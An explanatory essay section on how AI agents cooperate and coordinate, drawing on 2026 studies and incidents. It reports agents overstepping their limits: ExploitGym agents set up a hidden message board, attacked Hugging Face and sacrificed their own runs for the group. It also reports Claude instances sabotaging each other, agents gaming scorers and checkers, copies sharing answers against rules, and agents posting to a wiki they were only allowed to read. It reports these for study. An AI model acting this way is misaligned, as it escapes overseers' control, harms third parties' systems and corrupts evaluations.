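The ideas also changed as they spread. Over a chain of ten meetings, some lost their original content but kept spreading just as well. One began as a claim about America's technological dominance and ended as a concern for the type of computer the agents ran on. Each agent put the message in its own words, usually milder ones, and blended it with its existing instructions to be helpful.

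That is variation with partial inheritance, but the drift towards milder messages may not be selection. If every agent softens the messages it receives, messages become milder even when mild and harsh versions spread equally well. Selection did act when the researchers bred their starting messages for the ability to spread, but this was again domestication rather than natural selection.

Group structure affects how ideas spread, as it affects outcomes in stag hunt games. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that beliefs spread further among agents in tightly connected clusters. Removing a belief after a population had adopted it was harder than preventing its adoption. A false consensus could therefore persist after its original cause is gone.

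### Whether groups of agents become more ambitious

Anderson applies similar reasoning to "rogue swarms", groups of agents that work together without permission. He argues that these swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for three reasons.

An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck and recruit others, because the goal requires more computing power and access than one agent has.

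If agents in a swarm occasionally acquire new goals, those with more ambitious goals have more reason to seek influence, so their goals should spread further.

*Selection.* Whatever breaks up swarms, whether deliberate monitoring or chance, will spare the ones with the most persistent goals.

Anderson admits the evidence is mixed. It comes mainly from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The agents seem to have sought one another out mostly after getting stuck, as he would expect. After OpenAI unknowingly cleared their message board, they eventually set up another. But the swarm never moved on from its modest goal of getting the answers to the evaluation. It is also unclear how much the agents influenced one another, since an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for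 ways to cheat.

The argument about drift is the closest of the three to natural selection, and Anderson calls it the more speculative one. Formation explains who joins a swarm and involves no copying. The argument from selection has a gap, because a persistent goal need not be ambitious, as this swarm's goal shows. The argument also requires some form of inheritance. Suppose half of all swarms have persistent goals, and monitors break up 20% of those and 80% of the others. Swarms with persistent goals then make up 80% of the survivors. But if the next swarms form afresh from ordinary agents, their share returns to half. Anderson suggests that the effect could carry over because later models will learn from text about the incident, but he doesn't expect this to matter much.

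### What would show selection for cooperation

All three conditions for natural selection currently hold for model versions, with people doing most of the selecting, and for ideas in experiments. Large models that copy themselves still lack inherited variation. This evidence does not show whether selection is making AI systems more or less cooperative with one another.

To show that natural selection favors cooperation among AI systems, researchers would need to follow versions of a model, or of its instructions, that differ in how readily they help others. The helpful versions would have to become more common over several generations because they help. If they spread because buyers prefer helpful products, developers are artificially selecting for cooperation, and it will last only as long as the preference does. In Tewolde and colleagues' simulated population, cooperative models took over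 once the games allowed contracts or repeated play, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the researchers decided that high scores would lead to more copies.

A more telling test would vary which agents interact. Researchers could take two versions of an agent that differ only in helpfulness, copy each in proportion to its score, and pair the agents at random in some trials and mostly with their own version in others. If the more helpful version spread only when paired mostly with its own version, Hamilton's rule would explain the result. If it spread under both arrangements, helping must benefit the helper in some other way, for example because the agents it helps later help it.

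Papadopoulos and colleagues observed a behavior that might be worth testing this way. Gemini 3 Flash agents that had taken up harmful ideas often discussed converting or "purging" the agents that had not. This resembles the behavior of fire ants with a shared gene that leads them to kill queens without it. The agents' hostility would be a product of selection only if ideas that came with it spread further than the same ideas without it.

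## Whether copies of one AI model pursue a common goal

Copies of a model might also cooperate because they have the same goal, even without selection for cooperation. Two bodies of evidence from the summer of 2026 appear to conflict on whether they do. In an experiment at Anthropic, copies of one model sabotaged one another. At OpenAI, more than a thousand agents that were supposed to work alone found each other and built a working organisation within days, and some risked their own chance of success to help it.

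### Three copies and one program

Anthropic based its experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three instances of the same Claude model each had their own computer and instructions to rewrite a Python program on a fourth computer in another programming language. Each had a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each trial lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 trials with each model.

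The program could end up in only one language, so at least two of the three instances had to fail. Instances of every model soon concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another instance's work. An instance of Mythos Preview noted that cutting off the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but wondered whether an endless fight would be worse.

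Some trials ended by force, when one instance locked the others out, some ended when all but one gave up, and some ended in a truce that all three accepted. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its trials, whereas most trials with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not settle. Most trials with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Instances of the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability did not simply make the instances more peaceful.

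In many of the truces, the instances apologised, removed their malicious code, explained that they had conflicting instructions and asked for a human to step in. One instance of Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly". In several trials with Mythos 5, the instances instead held a tournament to see which language made the program run best. In one tournament, the Rust instance looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two instances lost, accepted the result and abandoned their instructions.

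Instances with different goals can still agree to a truce. No language wins while the fighting lasts, and a fair tournament gives each instance one chance in three, so even an instance that cared only about its own language would have a reason to agree to a truce settled that way. But if it lost, it would also have a reason to start fighting again, and the losing instances did not. They may have shared dispositions, such as keeping agreements or doing what the people in charge would want. Training gives such dispositions to every instance of a model, whatever its task. On this reading, the copies had different tasks but shared some values, and the models differed in how soon their copies put those values ahead of their tasks.

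The experiment shows that identical weights are not enough to make instances treat each other's success as their own. It had no groups that mixed different models, so it can't establish whether being copies made the instances more or less hostile.

Anthropic's models worked together when they had the same job. The company gave 45 agents identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and a forum where they could talk. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. A group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but the group also used about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the parts of the code that both searched, the group and the separate agents found flaws at about the same rate for the amount of text they used.

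### The agents that were supposed to be alone

The OpenAI agents had separate tasks, as the three Claude instances did, and nobody had told them to work together. The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

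On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into one program using one particular flaw, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Of the agents that later became involved, about 95% were instances of an unreleased research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

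Agents that got stuck looked for help and noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents had different programs to break into, but they all expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject any pass that had not come from the specified flaw. OpenAI was not running this check, but the agents believed it was, so anything one of them learned about the scorer seemed useful to all the others. On 11 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of finding clues about the scorer. They included over 90% of the 533 agents that had already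 been on the message board for at least four hours.

#### Coordinators and divided work

The agents named themselves, and the one that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research". Wijk and colleagues call the newcomer PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI asked them to leave out part of its name.

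PHASEONE[big] became the main coordinator. It divided the work into several lines of research and assigned each to particular agents, which often passed parts on to others. While active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received an assignment traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, where participants specialised in what they called "lanes". Agents with exactly the same task also worked in smaller teams.

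#### Rules and quarrels

Within days, the agents had conventions for owning a shared resource, putting a hold on it, and vetoing another agent's plans. In one team, only one agent was allowed to update a shared file. When the file disappeared and its owner stopped answering, a teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so the teammate replaced the file, and the owner thanked it after coming back.

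Some of these rules restrained the agents. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked the board to approve or veto this. Another agent objected that the email would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first dropped the idea. Both were by then part of a group engaged in hacking, so their restraint was limited. Several agents treated the board as a reasonable authority on what they could do, but only three to six across all the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did.

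The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, too little time for anyone to reply. Another found that somebody had changed its work despite a hold and, in the investigators' paraphrase, suspected a "reckless or malign" agent. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. They sent 429 signed messages, though one recipient seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

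#### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that carried them out, and the results would be useful only to the others. PHASEONE[big] often told an agent to recruit volunteers, and the recruiter looked for agents with little computing budget left and tried to persuade them. One volunteer received permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another, 53927, announced a dangerous test and never reported back, and the board then warned everyone not to repeat it.

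Some agents were reluctant to take part in the experiments. KAM1196A promised to join one, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent reminded it that its own score was probably lost anyway and said that the information would "save hundreds". KAM1196A reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go on. It apparently decided to continue, though the investigators could not confirm that it did. An agent called 49903 proposed a kind of risky experiment that others then carried out, but it cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing because the risk to its task seemed too high.

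### A final goal or a useful step

These agents worked towards the same thing for days, but they may not have wanted it for the same reason. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an intermediate goal is useful for getting something else. If all the tenants of a building lost their keys, they might search together for the caretaker's master key, although each tenant would only want to get into their own flat.

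The three Claude instances were competing over one program, and only one language could be used, whereas one OpenAI agent's pass took nothing away from another's. This difference is enough to explain most of the contrast between the two cases. Copies that each cared only about their own task would fight over a single program and share what they learned about a common obstacle, so neither case requires a common final goal.

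The reasons the OpenAI agents gave mostly fit this picture. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify why 100 agents had joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Most had several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
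| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment, or a share of divided work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

Nearly all of the agents sought something that would help with their own task, and only a fifth mentioned helping others. Training may well have pushed them towards passing the test. OpenAI found that the models behind the incident had earned rewards for unintended shortcuts during training, and did so more as it went on. It also found that running models with the instructions and software of its commercial products can make them more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems during the same test. This change would probably have made less difference if the agents had a settled goal of advancing the group. Anderson also describes the agents' goals as dependent on context, but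 warns that they can still be dangerous because a context that misleads one instance is likely to mislead many.

But reward-seeking leaves some behaviour unexplained. An agent that cared only about its own score would read everyone else's discoveries and contribute as little as possible. The investigators did not notice such free-riding. Most agents shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and explicit trades were rare. An agent that ends its own run for the sake of an experiment cannot benefit from the result. According to *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Cotra said in an interview that some agents helped the group after solving their own tasks legitimately.

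So some of the agents valued the success of others, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and its sacrifice would make each of 300 others one percentage point more likely to pass. On average, the others would gain three passes and the agent would lose 0.05. The sacrifice would be worthwhile if the agent valued each of their passes at one fiftieth of its own. Many of the volunteers believed they would fail anyway, so they expected to lose even less. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

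Agent 49903, which cancelled its experiment, had more to lose. It put the risk to its own task at perhaps over 20%, and the chance that the experiment would add anything at under 5%. An agent that valued every agent's pass as much as its own would have accepted those odds if success produced more than about four extra passes, and there were hundreds of agents on the board. The figures are rough, and the 5% may refer only to 49903's own benefit, but it seems to have put its own task far ahead of the group's.

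### What training with other agents could explain

OpenAI thinks the ExploitGym agents learned to collaborate in training. It trains its leading models to use a collaboration tool that lets a model start a few subagents, assign them parts of a task and exchange messages with them. The ExploitGym agents didn't have this tool, but OpenAI found rare cases in earlier training where agents without it had left notes in shared systems and other agents had found them and replied. Training rewarded some of this behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, became much more common.

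This explains why stuck agents thought to look for other agents, and why they accepted assignments so readily. A subagent's job is to do what a coordinating agent asks, and an agent that has learned this may also do what a stranger on a message board asks. That could be why KAM1196A reasoned that "We should obey collective."

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* argues that training as a subagent isn't enough to teach an agent to sacrifice its own score. An ordinary subagent submits no answer of its own, so it has no score to give up. The post proposes that OpenAI also trained agents in groups and rewarded each agent with the sum of the group's scores.

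Training agents on their group's total score would teach them to sacrifice their own tasks when that helps the group. Suppose each of five agents has a 20% chance of solving its task, so the group solves one on average. If one agent abandons its task to run an experiment, and the result raises the other four agents' chances to 50% each, the group solves two on average. Training on the group's total reinforces the sacrifice because it raises that agent's expected reward from 1 to 2, whereas training on individual scores discourages it because the agent's expected reward falls from 0.2 to 0. When trained on the group's total, all the agents receive the same reward, as in a common-payoff game.

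OpenAI has used shared rewards before. When it trained programs to play the video game Dota 2, a setting called "team spirit" determined how much weight each player gave to the team's average reward compared with its own. There is no public information on whether OpenAI did anything similar with the research model, and the hypothesis is a guess from the agents' behaviour. The post also notes that agents in Anthropic's experiments cooperated less smoothly, and suggests that intelligence alone might not produce such cooperation. The instances that fought over the programming language are weak evidence for this, because their tasks conflicted and those of the OpenAI agents did not. But Anthropic also had groups of agents build a computer game together, and many of these groups coordinated poorly despite their common task. This is some support for the post's suggestion, though the agents may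 have lacked skill rather than willingness.

One reader of the post suggests that subagent training could be enough after all. If developers reward subagents for the coordinating agent's success, a subagent can do well by following the instructions it encounters, without working out how they help the group. The reader compares this to ants, which follow scent trails left by other ants and can be misled by parasites. An agent trained this way would give up its own score when told to, even if nobody benefited, whereas an agent trained on group totals should do so when it judges that the group would gain, even if nobody asks.

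The incident has examples of both. Agents ran many of the most damaging experiments after being recruited and given explicit permission, which looks like obedience. But the first agents to run risky experiments for the others did so on their own initiative and described it as altruistic, and agent 49903 weighed the pros and cons and declined.

Anderson notes that in tests by the AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, though to a lesser extent. But Mythos 5 is also one of the models whose instances fought over the programming language. If Anthropic also trains its models as subagents, which Anderson thinks is likely but unconfirmed, that training could explain the coordination in both companies' models. He would find this explanation less worrying than the alternative, that models learn to band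 together as a general strategy for getting what they want.

### Imitation and group identity

Agents may also have joined in because others had. One recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, but added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson points out that such reasoning could spread bad behaviour through a group whose members would have been more restrained alone.

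The timing of the attack is consistent with imitation but doesn't prove it. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved before one of them announced a breakthrough on the morning of 11 July, and within hours nearly all were. But agents also learned from the announcement which line of research was most promising, and they might have switched to it just as quickly even if they ignored what their peers were doing. Imitation probably did more to make the attack seem acceptable than to make agents care about each other, since an agent can copy others without wanting them to succeed.

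A stronger kind of influence would change what an agent thinks it is. Some of the agents called their group "the collective", and others called it a swarm. In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas and colleagues argue that a model's sense of identity depends partly on what those it talks to assume about it, and that this identity affects its behavior. Messages that addressed an agent as part of a swarm might therefore have led it to think of itself that way and to write similar messages to the next agent to arrive. If an agent meant the whole group by "we", a self-interested goal such as "we should pass" would have become a common goal.

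However, other agents wrote of "peers" or "other agents", and "swarm" is a natural word for a thousand programs working on one problem. The transcripts could help settle whether identity was a cause. If it was, agents should have begun describing themselves as part of a collective before they began making sacrifices for it, and agents that never described themselves this way should have made fewer sacrifices.

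*Liquid intelligence*, another LessWrong post, goes further, suggesting that the agents hardly distinguished themselves from one another. Training rewards a model, not any particular agent running on it, so the model has little reason to learn to tell one agent from another. When an agent reads useful text by another, it may continue the other's work as though it were its own. The post adds that this would explain why the agents helped one another but didn't turn to the humans at the company.

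This seems at odds with much of what the agents did. They chose names, kept track of their own budgets, separated their own scores from the group's, and proved who had written a message. KAM1196A would have had nothing to agonise over if it had not distinguished itself from the others. The Claude instances distinguished themselves from their copies even more sharply. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a model can draw the boundary between itself and others in different places, and that its situation determines where.

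The post also rejects the explanation based on group rewards. In its test, GPT-5.6 Sol played a game with copies of itself about contributing to a common pool, and its level of cooperation differed only very slightly from that of GPT-4.1 nano, a small older model. But the test was small, and Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the incident. Such games are also an unreliable guide, because the earlier results for models told that they were playing themselves depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

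### How far to trust the stated reasons

Much of the evidence for altruism, and for most of the explanations of it, comes from text that the agents wrote while reasoning. The computer scientist Newport argues in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that this text may reveal little about why they acted. He cites studies in which models gave plausible reasons that had nothing to do with how they had reached their answers. He adds that models were trained on many stories about rebellious machines and are more likely to write in that style when a prompt mentions that they are AI systems. The agents could have been imitating those stories when they wrote about sacrifice and the collective, and their actions could have had some other cause.

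He also objected at first to the word "swarm", because such groups usually consist of one program that starts others to keep its prompts short. He corrected this on 1 September, after the investigators' report showed that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent agents. He added that the model was reportedly tuned for cooperation, so some communication between the agents may have been unsurprising.

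One of Newport's readers replied that describing the agents as having goals is useful because it leads to predictions that could fail. For example, if the agents had not believed that a scorer would examine how they reached their answers, they should not have spent days learning about the scorer. The attributed beliefs and goals only have to predict what the agents do next, even if the agents aren't conscious or their reasoning isn't a faithful record.

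The agents' actions are also some evidence, apart from what they wrote. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, agents posted tools they didn't need themselves, and some ended their own runs in experiments designed by others. A borrowed script could explain why an agent wrote "altruistic", but the agent still gave up something useful to itself. Newport's objection does more to weaken attempts to explain why the agents acted this way, because an obedient agent, an imitator and an altruist might all have done the same thing and given the same reason.

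Wijk and colleagues also warn that they could read only a fraction of the material, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. Sol made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They did not have time to check the classifications in the table above closely.

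They believe their transcripts cover a bit more than 90% of the activity on the board, so missing data is probably a smaller problem than the restriction on what they could investigate. Most of the explanations are about how training produced the behaviour, which they were not allowed to study. OpenAI also redacted some details and has withdrawn the research model from use, so nobody outside the company can run the same agents again.

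### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could fairly easily set up a harmless version of the sacrifice. Each of 20 agents would have its own puzzle and a 50% chance of solving it. Any agent could give up its attempt to test a tool for the others, which would raise the chances of the other 19 by an amount the researchers choose. An agent whose only goal is to solve its own puzzle should never volunteer. An agent whose goal is to get as many puzzles solved as possible should volunteer whenever the tool adds more than about 2.6 percentage points to each of the others' chances, because 19 times 2.6 is about 50, the percentage-point chance the volunteer gives up.

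The researchers could then change one thing at a time, and the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What should make an agent more willing to give up its attempt |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Nothing, unless its own chance is already close to zero |
| Training on group totals | A larger benefit to the others, even if nobody asks |
| Training as a subagent | An instruction from a coordinator, even if the benefit is tiny |
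| Imitation | News that other agents have given up theirs |
| Group identity | Messages that address it as part of a collective |

Several of these might matter at once. To find out what training contributes, researchers would also need to train three copies of one model further: one on tasks it does alone, one as a subagent, and one in groups that share a total score. If only the third copy volunteered without being asked, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis about group rewards. Researchers could also record the agents' written reasons, but they should base the comparison on how often the agents volunteer.

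None of these variations fully settles whether copies share a final goal, because an agent can help others a great deal and still prefer its own success. To test for a shared goal, the researchers could offer a single prize that only one agent can collect, and that some can collect more easily than others. Copies that cared only about their combined result would leave the prize to whichever copy could collect it most easily, while copies with separate goals would compete for it, as the three Claude instances did over the programming language.

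## Whether copies can settle on one plan without arranging it

Copies that wanted the same result would still have to pick the same way of getting it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first found one another in a software store, though nobody had told them to meet there.

Schelling asked how people coordinate when they cannot talk. Two friends who lose each other in an unfamiliar city may both head for the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it. The station is a Schelling point, a choice that agents converge on without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

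Copies of a model should find Schelling points more easily than people, who may disagree about which landmark is the obvious one. Copies have the same weights, so they will usually find the same things obvious. A copy doesn't have to think about its partner, because its ordinary answer has a good chance of matching the partner's.

### Naming the same city

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this advantage. They put 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number, to 301 people and 16 language models. Some had only to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching a partner, and some earned a reward for differing from one. People had other people as partners, and the table pairs each model with a copy of itself:

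| Reward | Two people agreed | Two copies agreed |
|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% |

Even with no reason to match, copies agreed more often than people who were trying to. The models also changed their answers when they had to match. They said 1 about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 79% of the time when their answers had to match. This looks like a Schelling point, since the models chose 1 in order to match, not out of habit.

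### A quiz and a public wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents met on an obscure public German wiki, where they traded answers and techniques for getting around their restrictions. Their research task allowed them to read the web but not to write on it, but they found a way to post. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, September 2026) describes the case, and Clark quotes it at length in *Import AI 472* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers soon found agents' traces on other sites, so the agents had not all settled on one place.

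It is still unclear how so many agents came to the same wiki. It had page listings, so later agents could have found earlier ones by browsing. To study guessing alone, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, built a simpler wiki with no listings or search.

In their game, copies of one model take the same four-question quiz. Each question asks what share of workers in a particular US state have construction jobs. The researchers made up the answers, so no copy could know them from training. Each copy has private notes with two of the four answers, and half of the copies have the answer to any given question. In each round, a copy may add text to one wiki page and then read one page before answering. It can open a page only by typing the exact title. The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's and don't mention that the other players are copies.

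In one game with four copies, the two that had the answer for Kansas posted it on a page whose title restated the question. One of the two copies without the answer typed the same title and used the answer it found. The other looked under "Kansas", found nothing and guessed.

Tan and colleagues counted how often a copy that lacked an answer got it right after reading it on another copy's page. They call this the collusion rate. Because it is a rate per opportunity, it does not rise just because larger groups have more opportunities. It rose all the same:

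| Copies in the group | Average of five models | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 34% | 21% | 0% |
| 16 | 39% | 73% | 58% | 3% |
| 128 | 56% | 93% | 87% | 13% |

The models differed mostly in how often they posted. Copies of Qwen3-8B that had an answer posted it about nine times in ten, whereas copies of Qwen3-32B hardly ever did.

### Why larger groups meet more often

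A copy that lacks an answer needs only one holder to have posted it under the title it reads. Suppose that *h* copies hold the answer, and each has a chance *m* of having posted it there. The chance that all of them miss is (1 − *m*)^*h*, so the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*h*.

If *m* is 0.2, the chance is 20% with one holder and 83% with eight, even if no copy gets better at guessing.

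The measured rates grow more slowly than this because *m* is not the same for every copy. If half the copies read a popular title that each holder uses with probability 0.4, and the other half read titles that no holder uses, the average *m* is still 0.2. But eight holders then give a rate of only 49%, and adding more cannot raise it above 50%. Tan and colleagues therefore estimated a separate chance for each copy from two-player games and averaged the results. For the five models in groups of up to 16, the predictions were typically within one or two percentage points of the measured rates.

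In groups of 32 or more copies, four of the five models shared more than predicted. With 128 copies, Gemma's rate was 93% against a predicted 79%, and Qwen3-8B's was 87% against a predicted 75%. This is largely because of precedent, meaning what a copy can see that others have already done. In a group of 64, Gemma copies posted their own next answer 38% of the time after reading a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68% of the time after reading one with 32 to 63.

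To check that the page caused the increase in posting, the researchers planted a page from a 64-copy game in two-player games. Posting rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large group. In a further test, posting rose more when the planted answers were about a different state, and so useless to the reader, than when they were the ones it needed. This suggests that the copies weren't just returning a favour for a useful answer. Gemma seems to have taken the notes as evidence that posting is normal on this wiki.

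Precedent also led some Qwen3-8B copies to give up on the wiki after they read a page that had only their own note on it. This happened to 23% of copies in pairs and about 1% in groups of 128, where a copy's note is seldom the only one on a page. Qwen3-4B's extra sharing had a different cause. Its copies preferred answers that appeared in several notes, and larger groups put more matching notes on each page.

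### Mixed groups and more capable models

Two Gemma copies chose the same wiki title 64% of the time and two Qwen3-8B copies 30% of the time, but a Gemma copy and a Qwen copy did so only 5% of the time. The wiki's titles are case-sensitive, and the two models differed in both wording and capitalisation. After the name of the state, Qwen wrote "construction occupation share" about half the time, and Gemma never did. Gemma's most common choice was "Construction Employment Share".

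Copies in a mixed group therefore found answers mostly on pages by their own model, as if each model's copies formed a separate, smaller group. A group of eight Gemma and eight Qwen copies had a rate of 60%, while the unmixed Gemma and Qwen groups averaged 66%. Every mixture that Tan and colleagues compared this way had a lower rate than the average for unmixed groups of the same models. For groups of 16 made up of three models, the difference was 9 to 16 percentage points.

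This gives some support to Drexler's advice to use varied systems, but the protection is modest. Sixteen Qwen copies on their own had a rate of 58%, so replacing half of them with Gemma copies did not reduce sharing. Mixing the models helped only in comparison with an all-Gemma group.

More capable models did not share more. Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in groups of 16 and ranked them by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Under the rule against sharing, the sharing rate tended to fall as scores rose, mainly because the four Claude models hardly shared. Without the rule, there was no clear trend.

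A low sharing rate can have different causes. Claude Opus 4.6 never shared with the rule in place, but without it, the copies settled on one page title and the sharing rate was 55%. The copies could evidently coordinate, and the rule stopped them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 rarely used the wiki in either case, so their rates of about zero don't show whether their copies could have done the same. Gemma shared more with the rule (73%) than without it (62%). The rule may have prompted some of the sharing, though the experiment can't confirm this.

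The researchers also tried telling Gemma that the other players were copies of it with the same weights, instead of just "other instances of the same agent". This raised the rate by 18 points in groups of four but made little difference in groups of 16 or more. Under either description, the copies put more than nine in ten of their first notes on one title. Being told about the shared weights made them more willing to post, but they didn't need that information to choose the same title.

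### When copies should differ

Schelling also asked people to name heads or tails, with a win if their answers matched, and most said heads. If they had needed different answers to win, heads being the obvious choice would not have helped, because they would also have needed to know which player should say tails. This problem is hardest for identical agents, such as the two taxis that cannot decide which of them drives to work, because they have no differences to help them assign the roles.

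In Ballestero and colleagues' study, copies gave the same answer less often when they were rewarded for differing, but they still did so 27% of the time. Copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time, about as often as when they were trying to match. This is partly because language models are poor at choosing at random. Copies differed more often when told to write a long list of valid answers and pick one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, also helped, but it made matching harder.

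*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is for copies to do well both at making the same choice and at making different ones. Two copies had ten steps to collect eight targets and could not communicate. In some games a target counted only if both chose it in the same step, and in others only if exactly one did. Copies that simply reasoned about what they saw finished 97% of the games that required matching and 41% of those that required differing. Telling each copy to predict the other raised the completion rate to 73% in the differing games but lowered it to 87% in the matching games.

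Some of this failure is unavoidable for agents that choose independently in the same way. With eight targets, two such agents have at least a one in eight chance of colliding, however they randomise. Their chance of collecting all eight in four steps without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

Labelling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" was not enough by itself, because the labels don't determine which target each copy takes. The copies succeeded when each first worked out whether the targets required them to match or differ, then derived a division of labour for the whole team and took the part that went with its label. For example, the leader might take the first target on the list and the follower the second. Copies are good at deriving the same division, and with this method they finished at least 99% of games of both kinds.

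Agents without labels can make their own. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes agents that each generate a random string of bits and share it once. The order of the strings then determines which agent does what. Two agents with ten bits each would tie about once in a thousand attempts.

Some failures in Anthropic's tests were less tidy. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, the name "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents could talk to one another and were free to make anything impressive, yet more than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program for drawing realistic images.

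The job queue is the most extreme case. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way of coordinating. They wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. Conformity may not be the whole explanation, though. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, and a group of quite different agents might have flooded the queue for the same reason.

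Copies do not always act alike. Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. One agent discovered how to fool the automatic checker. By the end, 9% of the agents had used the trick, 5% had joined in after hesitating, 24% had refused and protested, and 62% had never noticed. The agents shared a model and a rule against cheating, but those that learned of the trick each had their own history of work by then. Anthropic expects agents outside its tests to vary more for this reason.

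### Sharing one project

Duplicated effort does little damage when the parts of a job are independent. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the other agents' work. The group with a forum and the agents that worked separately found only 12 of the same flaws, so running both was worthwhile. The overlap was small partly because Anthropic told the separate agents where to look, while the group chose for itself.

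Building a game together was harder, because one agent's change can break another's. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a fantasy game and tracked what fraction of their proposed changes ended up in the shared version. This fraction fell as groups grew, most steeply for the oldest models. Eighty agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes, but most were left out, often because they conflicted with one another.

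Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Assigning teams or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. The difference between Sonnet 5 and the older models suggests that copies do not inevitably have trouble with shared work.

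### Conventions that form through repeated meetings

In the quiz, copies mostly had to guess right the first time, but agents that meet repeatedly can build up a convention. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in 2025 that groups of language-model agents can agree on a name for something without a central coordinator. They also found that a group can lean towards one name even when its members show no preference when asked separately.

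*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as such groups grow. In each encounter, two randomly picked agents each choose one of two words. Each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five encounters. For large groups, the researchers simulated the agents' choices using probabilities they had measured in the models.

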